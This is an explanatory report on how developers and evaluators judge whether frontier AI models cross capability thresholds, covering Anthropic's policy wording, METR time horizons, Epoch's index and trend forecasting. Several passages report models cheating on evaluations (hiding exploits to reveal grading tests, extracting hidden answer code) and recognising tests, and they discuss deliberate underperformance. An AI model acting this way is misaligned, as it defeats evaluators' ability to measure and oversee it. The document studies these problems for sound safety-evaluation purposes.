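# Combining trend data and expert judgment to decide whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold

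## What a capability-threshold judgment is and who makes one

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish policies that list dangerous abilities and what the company will do once a model has them. Two such abilities are helping a person with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon and doing AI research without people. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or authority has said it will act. A *threshold judgment* is a stated conclusion that a model has crossed, has not crossed, or may have crossed such a threshold.

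Developers and their reviewers have to infer an ability like that from test scores, the pace of past progress, trials in which people work with the model, and specialists' opinions, because nobody can observe it directly. In 2025 and 2026, these sources often supported different conclusions.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a capability threshold as a prespecified level of ability. A model reaching that level signals that risk will rise meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that the company needs stronger ones. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as misuse filters, limits on access, and security for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). A capability threshold differs from a *risk threshold*, which is a limit on the probability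 and severity of harm, and from a *training compute threshold*, which is an amount of computation used in training. A company can judge that a model has crossed a capability threshold without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

### What follows from a verdict

For example, the weapons threshold in that 2025 policy is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic has a new model that is notably more capable than the last one it fully tested, staff map the ways an attacker could use the model and test the skills those attacks require. They try to draw out the model's best performance (capability elicitation) and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether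 the evidence shows that the model is safely below the threshold.

If Anthropic can show that a model is below the threshold, it keeps the existing safeguards. If it can't, it acts as though the model had crossed, even when nobody has shown that it did. Before release, it adds misuse filters and tighter security for the weights. For a model already on the market, it can use stopgaps, such as blocking answers in one field, and if those fail it withdraws the model. It also pauses the training of equally capable models until the security is in place, and notifies a US government body. Anthropic therefore focuses on *ruling out*, which means showing that a model is below the threshold. It activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026), in the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, described such steps as precautions taken while it was still unsure whether its models had crossed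 the threshold.

That post also announced weaker consequences for crossing a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, requires the company to delay only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with similarly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. Crossing the AI research threshold also triggers an outside review if the public version of the company's risk report omits too much for readers to check its conclusions, so a verdict now does more to force disclosure than a pause.

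### Who issues what

Developers make the judgments that trigger commitments. Anthropic released the first version of its framework in September 2023. Within months, OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind adopted its Frontier Safety Framework, both broadly similar to Anthropic's. The commitments are mostly self-imposed, and each company can rewrite its own. California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

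Independent evaluators check developers' judgments. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Public institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, but they mostly describe abilities and risks and let the company decide whether a model has crossed its threshold. Forecasting groups such as the Forecasting Research Institute collect dates and probabilities from specialists and practiced forecasters. A forecast of when an ability will arrive helps a developer set its safety margin, meaning how far below a threshold to start acting, but it isn't a judgment about whether a current model has crossed that threshold.

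### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

Test scores are the easiest evidence to collect, and they are good evidence of low risk as long as models fail the tests. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing did not show that the risk was high either, because answering questions about a pathogen is different from growing one. This problem is called *saturation*. Once models score near the top of a test, their scores no longer show which is more capable.

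So Anthropic supported a human trial in a working laboratory. Such trials measure *uplift*, how much better or faster people do a task with the model than without it, which is much closer to what the threshold is about. The results were ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time the trial ended, and this will happen to most careful trials at the present pace of AI development.

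If a measure of ability has grown steadily for years, a developer can use the trend to estimate the next model's score before anyone tests it. But the trend describes general progress, and it takes judgment to infer a specific dangerous ability from a general score. Progress may also speed up or slow down, which would make the estimate wrong.

That leaves expert opinion, which is quick to gather and can address the exact question in the policy. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows its weakness. The company had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the relevant tests had saturated, and the verdict rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR (2026), summarizing its original review, judged that the survey gave little evidence about the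 level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers (ones whose stated confidence matches how often they are right) from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR nevertheless agreed with the verdict, though on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It was persuaded by its own tests after the model's release and by the lack of any public report since then that the model had automated research in a key field. Neither would have settled the matter alone. The lack of a report is weak evidence, but so many people were using the model by then that it would be surprising if the model could replace researchers.

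### Two wordings of the AI research threshold

Someone has to define a risk threshold in writing before anyone can weigh evidence that an AI system has crossed it. Anthropic has rewritten its AI research threshold three times in 2026. This threshold matters because a model that greatly speeds up AI research could soon lead to models with every other dangerous ability.

The March 2025 policy had two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. It would reach the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. To quantify this, Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and early 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew about 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase each year, and that improvements made after training were equivalent to roughly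 another 3-fold. Together, these multiply to about a 35-fold yearly increase in "effective compute", meaning the increase in computation that would have produced the same gain by itself. Two years of such progress in one year would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

The lower threshold requires comparing a model with a person in a job. Anthropic used to rule it out by showing that a model could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and so could not do a researcher's job. Success on these tasks does not settle whether a model could do the job, because a junior researcher also has to pick up context, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and keep a project moving for months. Anthropic therefore relied on the judgment of 16 employees who had worked with both models and junior researchers. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic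 (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the lower level and kept a version of the upper one, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or merely doubling the productivity of researchers. The second is a much lower bar, because researchers' labor is only one input to progress, alongside computing power for experiments and for training. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, roughly estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that labor would have to speed up perhaps tenfold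 to keep overall progress at double its old rate. In April Anthropic settled on the first meaning, the pace of progress.

The April wording, in version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, compared actual progress with the rate the company would expect if AI were not contributing significantly. The July wording added a second comparison. Anthropic now counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

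- Its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it sustained before AI helped much, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automated research, and not from more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

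An invented example shows the effect of the second comparison. Suppose a company's models gained at most 10 points a year on some scale of ability before AI contributed much. Easy improvements have since run out, and the models would now gain only 6 points a year without AI, but they gain 12 with it. This meets the threshold under the April wording, because 12 is twice 6. Under the July wording, the models would have to gain 20 points a year, twice the earlier maximum. Anthropic's reason for the change is that AI in such a case is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and may continue to do only that, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process. The argument is reasonable, but the change also makes the threshold harder to meet. So does a smaller edit in the same sentence, which in April required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration and by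 July required that this seem likely.

The July wording requires very different evidence from a job assessment. Someone has to place models from several years on one scale, decide when AI began to contribute significantly, and take the best sustained stretch before that date as the baseline. They must also judge whether AI caused the acceleration, though the policy requires only that this be plausible. Because the wording is "observes or expects", a forecast doubling counts too. A forecast can give timely warning, whereas a doubling can be observed only once the acceleration is under way, but outsiders have less to check in a forecast. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its expectations, while Cotra had argued days earlier that observed progress already met it.

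### Vague thresholds and moving ones

Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that capability levels set in advance were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The ambiguity did limited harm inside the company, because the rule was to add safeguards when in doubt. It did more harm outside, because Anthropic had hoped to use a crossing to persuade governments and competitors to act, and a company persuades few people when it can say only that its model may have crossed a threshold.

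Vagueness also makes the rule about doubt unclear. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat the entry-level threshold as crossed if it could not rule that out. It said that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what a crossing would have required. That was prudent, but outsiders cannot tell how much doubt would have counted as a crossing.

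Revision creates a different problem. As models approach a threshold, the company rereads the wording and decides, sometimes correctly, that it is wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but expects developers to find a way around any threshold that a seemingly harmless model technically crosses. His *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that the bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event should be much higher than it is, and that companies should sometimes keep a commitment they have come to think mistaken and accept the consequences. He also expects that a company would act on an obviously risky model that technically fell short of a threshold. If both predictions are right, a company's general judgment predicts its behavior better than the written threshold does.

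Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" capable groups. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The models may not have met the old threshold either, because it concerned weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic could easily resolve this doubt by publishing a judgment under the old wording alongside each judgment under the new.

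### What experts want from thresholds

The largest body of expert opinion on these questions predates all of these disputes. It comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The researchers invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network of AI policy specialists, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives a selection, with the statements shortened.

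| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Companies should add safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 1.23 |
| The limits of current model tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Panels of many stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
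| Capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses | 0.50 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The researchers used "future-proof" to mean that thresholds should be updated frequently, though they concede that some respondents may have read it as robustness to change. If the experts understood the term as intended, they favored regular updates almost as strongly as they worried about conflicts of interest. Their answers suggest that rewriting thresholds is less troubling than the fact that the company being judged does it alone.

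Respondents agreed much less about computing power. Compute is easy to measure, and outsiders can easily verify it, but it is a poor proxy for danger. Most agreed that it should never be the sole basis for judging a risk unacceptable. The disagreement persists in current proposals. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework that would cover large developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

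Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of those surveyed, also answered differently from the rest. They were less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33) and less concerned about the limits of model tests (0.67 against 1.45). The second difference is a problem because companies' own judgments depend on those tests.

Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask experts whether thresholds are a good tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that they are. Some respondents questioned this unprompted. The experts also showed little support for automatic rules. When asked whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict decision, such as a ban on deployment, they gave a mean score of 0.00, which the researchers attribute mainly to the unreliability of available risk estimates.

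## Building a record of progress from test results

Anthropic's July wording requires comparing models from several years on one scale, but a single test rarely covers that span. Tests that were hard for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, are too easy for 2026 models, and GPT-4 would score close to zero on tests that still challenge those models. To work around this, METR converts a model's results into a task length, and the research group Epoch AI combines many existing tests into a *capability index*, which gives each model one score.

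### From pass rates to a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

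METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timing them on each task. It asks them to finish as fast as they can and gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable timings, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate.

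METR staff then connect the model to a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and manages its successive steps) and tune the setup on a few practice tasks. They run the model six times on each real task, and each run either passes or fails.

The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. In a note by its researcher Alexander Barry, METR (2026) sets out the formula for the probability *p* that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t*:

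*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Plotted against the logarithm of *t*, this is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar ones. The formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

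Suppose a model passes 80% of its runs on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1 fits these results exactly, and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a flatter curve, say *β* = 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes. Real models can have a similar ratio between the two horizons. By Barry's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

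METR also refits the curve many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish much faster. It is also an average across tasks, so a model doesn't have an even chance of passing every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nor can a developer use the horizon to estimate how likely a model is to fail in the fifth hour of a job that has gone well so far. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the falling success curve reflects both how the risk of failure changes during a task and how tasks differ from one another, and that results from many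 separate tasks can't distinguish the two.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

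A horizon is also specific to a kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa, one of its main developers, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks (METR, 2026). METR's headline series mostly covers software, so it is fairly directly relevant to thresholds for AI research but only loosely relevant to those for biological weapons.

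### From a partly filled table to an index

METR needs its own tasks and its own human timings. Epoch AI instead uses scores that already exist, which form a table of models and tests with most of the cells empty, because few models have taken every test. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assigns each model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and predicts the score as

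score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model 2 points above the difficulty should score 88%. Here is an invented table with three models and two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not tested |
| Model 2 | 88% | 50% |
| Model 3 | not tested | 88% |

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so let Test A have difficulty 0. Model 1 scores 50% on it and gets ability 0, while Model 2 scores 88% and gets ability 2. Model 2 scores 50% on Test B, so Test B must have difficulty 2. Model 3 scores 88% on Test B and gets ability 4. Models 1 and 3 can therefore be placed 4 points apart even though they have no test in common. The same calculation gives an estimate of about 12% for Model 1 on Test B, which it didn't take. Real scores never agree this neatly, so a computer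 searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

The comparison here depends entirely on Model 2, which is a weakness. Suppose some of Test B's answers had leaked into Model 2's training data, and it would have scored 27% without them. Test B's difficulty would then be 3 and Model 3's ability would be 5, so the leak would have lowered Model 3's estimated ability by a full point. In a large table, other scores dilute such errors, but there may be few scores linking old models to new ones. Epoch AI said the limiting factor in its analysis of whether AI progress has accelerated was the shortage of tests that span many generations of models, and it wanted more tests from outside programming and mathematics.

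The paper's ability estimates rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the calculation used no release dates, which is some reassurance that the scale captures something real. But a point on the index has no everyday meaning. Nobody knows what score a model would need to replace a researcher, and a high rank doesn't show that it could. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch staff gave six models tasks from their own work, and that none of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

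### Too few long tasks

Both measures lose precision as tests saturate. METR's becomes imprecise at long time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the enlarged suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just 5 of those. None was longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

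Because there is so little data on the longest tasks, results on other tasks can change the horizon estimate in odd ways. Barry altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on trivial tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When Barry left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon dropped to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

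The problem also affected estimates for earlier models. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people drew large conclusions from just 14 tasks in 2025. It also shows that the fitted curve can misrepresent a model's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, but METR put its time horizon at 59 minutes because its failures on all the tasks between two and four hours pulled the whole curve down.

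The human times are rough as well. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times are more likely to be overestimates, which makes the best models look more capable than they are. His tentative correction would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. Other corrections go the opposite way. METR ignores the attempts in which people failed, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. It isn't clear which error is larger. The same analysis found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The record is therefore much better evidence of the pace of progress than of whether a model has reached a given number of hours, which is what a threshold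 in hours would depend on.

### Scores that misstate what a model can do

Some runs pass because the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used for grading. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR concluded that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

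A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator scores runs in which it cheated. Suppose a model passes four of six runs on a task, two of them by cheating. Its success rate is 67% if the evaluator accepts all the passes, 50% if the two runs are discarded, and 33% if they count as failures. None of these is clearly right. Accepting the two runs credits the model with an ability it didn't show, but counting them as failures could understate its ability, because it might also have solved the task honestly. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspect runs, and several people review these before the scores are settled. Any cheating that these checks miss inflates the result.

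Weak capability elicitation has the opposite effect, making a model look less capable than it is. METR has unusually clean evidence on this, because it switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect and ran five models on the same tasks in both. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Much of this may be noise, since only o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly differently task by task, both higher in Vivaria, and o3's two horizons were nearly identical on the enlarged set of tasks. But the comparison probably understates the problem, because one careful team ran both setups. An outside group with a few days' access may draw out less of a model's ability than its developer can, or than users will after months of practice.

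A model may also recognize that it is being tested, and could then hold back. According to a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, three researchers had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. This is mainly a problem for the alignment tests, since a model that recognizes them can behave well only on those. The finding doesn't show that any model has deliberately failed a capability test, but a low score still can't rule out a dangerous ability without a further check.

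One such check is to read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. This check works only as long as models write down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could make the measurements misleading, which increased METR's confidence but required METR to trust OpenAI's answers.

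### Models missing from the record

METR adds a model to its public series of time-horizon estimates once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't have the staff to test every model. In mid-2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without an estimate. METR tells readers not to treat the series as a complete record of the most capable models.

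Unreleased models leave a larger gap in the public record, because a company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. The record then shows when customers got access to new abilities, while a threshold on AI research concerns what the company's own staff can use. A developer can fill the gap with internal data, but outside readers can't check that data in the same way.

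### METR's update of November 2026

By the autumn, METR's suite had become too easy for the best models. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published results on new, harder tasks, many of them much longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On those with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

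The 27-hour figure and Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure come from different task suites, so a chart should not present them as directly comparable. When METR last changed its tasks, in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed.

The update also covered work that a program can't grade. Developers train models heavily on automatically graded problems, and any automatically graded test resembles that training. A model could therefore improve quickly on such tests but much less at choosing a research direction, where the feedback is slow and vague. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's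 researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

Models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This seems inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Two verbal ratings a year apart are also weak evidence of a trend, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

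Anthropic's AI research threshold covers two cases, models replacing a company's entire research staff and models doubling the pace of progress. These results are much stronger evidence against the first case than the second. Research scientists routinely design useful evaluations, so models that can't do this are unlikely to replace the entire staff. Progress could still double if people chose the research directions and models did the rest.

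### Whether to accept a data point

Most of these errors have a known direction. Poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance make a model look weaker than it is, so they matter most to someone trying to rule out a crossing. Cheating and leaked answers make it look stronger, so they matter most to someone trying to show one. A reviewer can go through the following checks before adding a score to the record:

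1. Count the tasks that the model still fails. If it passes nearly all of them, enter a lower bound, such as "above 16 hours", and leave the exact figure out of any trend.
2. Find out which version of the tests produced the score. Rerun some older models on the new version before joining the two series, and reject the combined series if nobody has done so.
3. Score the cheating runs both as passes and as failures. If the two results fall on opposite sides of the level that matters, don't use the score until people have read the runs.
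4. Compare results on public and private tasks. A large gap calls for a look at the individual tasks, because it may come from leaked answers or from a few problems that suit the model.
5. Ask whether the testers gave the model tools, time and a token budget at least as good as a determined user would have. If they didn't, the score is only a lower bound and can't rule anything out.
6. Before relying on a low score, look for evidence that the model was trying, such as a review of its reasoning. An honestly earned high score doesn't need this check.
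7. Use the whole interval. If its upper end reaches the threshold, the score doesn't rule out a crossing, however low the central estimate is.
8. Record when the developer first had the model working as well as when it was released, and mark the date as unknown if the developer won't say.

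## Extending the trend and checking whether it has changed

Stronger safeguards take time to build, so a developer usually wants to know both the current score and how soon it will reach the level that matters. The standard method is to fit a line to past scores and extend it.

### Fitting a straight line to the logarithm

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line. For a time horizon *H* at date *t*, measured in months, the line is

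log₂ *H* = *a* + *b* *t*

Here *b* is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/*b* months. A least-squares fit picks the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line. A capability index such as Epoch AI's already rises in a roughly straight line, so it needs no logarithm.

METR chose an exponential after testing other curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025. A straight line in hours and a hyperbola both fitted much worse. METR also rejected an S-curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

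The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Over the 20 months to November 2026, the horizon would double 20/7 = 2.9 times, to about 7 hours, with the 7-month doubling time that METR first published. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, it would double 5.6 times, to about 47 hours. They measured horizons of up to 27 hours. Growing from 1 hour to 27 takes log₂ 27 = 4.75 doublings, so the implied doubling time is 20/4.75, or about 4.2 months.

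The doubling times of 4.2 and 3.6 months are compatible. A trend line that doubles every 3.6 months and ends at 27 hours passes through 34 minutes in March 2025. METR's 95% interval for that month's best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 32 to 106 minutes. That uncertainty alone allows doubling times from 3.5 to 5.1 months. The two measurements also come from different sets of tasks. But a 7-month doubling time would require a March 2025 horizon of almost 4 hours, well above the top of METR's interval.

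### What a forecast interval has to cover

A forecast should include a range, but the range that statistical software produces is usually too narrow. Four of METR's estimates from January 2026 show why.

| Model | Months after February 2025 | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 1.7 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 320 | 8.32 |

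The fitted line rises by 0.25 doublings a month, a doubling time of 4 months, and reaches 47 hours in November 2026. The textbook 95% interval around that forecast, in doublings, is

± *k* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n* + (*T* − *m*)² / Σ(*tᵢ* − *m*)²)

where *s* is the typical distance of the points from the line (0.33 doublings), *n* is the number of models, *T* is the forecast date, *tᵢ* are the release dates, *m* is their average, and *k* is a multiplier that is large for small samples (4.3 for four points). The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the data. The result is 3.8 doublings either way, or anything from 3 hours to 670.

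This interval shrinks fast as more models are added, but it covers only the scatter around the line, not uncertainty about whether these are the right data or whether a line is the right shape. The same calculation gives a forecast of 26 hours without Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 116 hours without Opus 4.5.

The choice of first year for the data matters about as much. METR's January estimates of the doubling time were 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. Projecting Opus 4.5's horizon one year ahead at these rates gives 19, 37 and 92 hours. METR's 95% interval for the middle estimate, 107 to 161 days, excludes the other two estimates. This is expected because the interval describes how far the estimate would move with a fresh set of tasks, but a reader could easily mistake it for the whole uncertainty.

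Some measurement errors shift a trend line without changing its slope. If every human time is too long by the same factor, for example, the whole line moves up. This is why ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length does change the slope, because the newest models' horizons depend on the longest tasks. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Cheating may be another source. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

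The shape of the curve is the hardest choice to defend. A reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to the logarithm of the horizon, and all four described the past about equally well. The table shows when each would reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
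| Straight line | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Even these ranges are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. The slowdown has not appeared. By November METR's doubling time was 3.6 months, shorter than the 131 days (about 4.3 months) it had found in January for models since 2023. But the paper's stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and the table supports that point.

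A forecaster can run every defensible combination of trend shape, starting year and task set, weight each one, and report the range of the pooled results. With equal weight on the straight line and the quadratic, the range for a one-month horizon spans about two years. Much of the forecaster's work is then choosing the weights, which requires judgment.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes doing this informally. In January 2026, the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster, and set her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. When Opus 4.6 came in at about 12 hours in February, she thought her forecast was much too low. However, November's figure of 27 hours, which came from different tasks, is close to her original median.

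### Telling a jump from a trend break

When a model lands far above the line, the cause may be a one-off jump, after which the old rate resumes from a higher level, or a trend break, after which progress stays faster. Both fit into one equation:

*y* = *a* + *b* *t* + *J* · (*s* + *c* (*t* − *T*))

*J* is 0 before date *T* and 1 from then on. The size of the jump is *s* and the change in slope is *c*. A single model after *T* can't separate the two, because either one could explain its score. Two models determine both exactly but leave no data to check them against. At least three models are needed, and more if the scores are noisy.

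Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model comes out two months after the last one and scores 8 points higher. If this is a one-time jump, the next leading model two months later should gain about 2.5 points, compared with about 8 if it is a break in the trend. Waiting for that model is often more informative than any further analysis of the present one.

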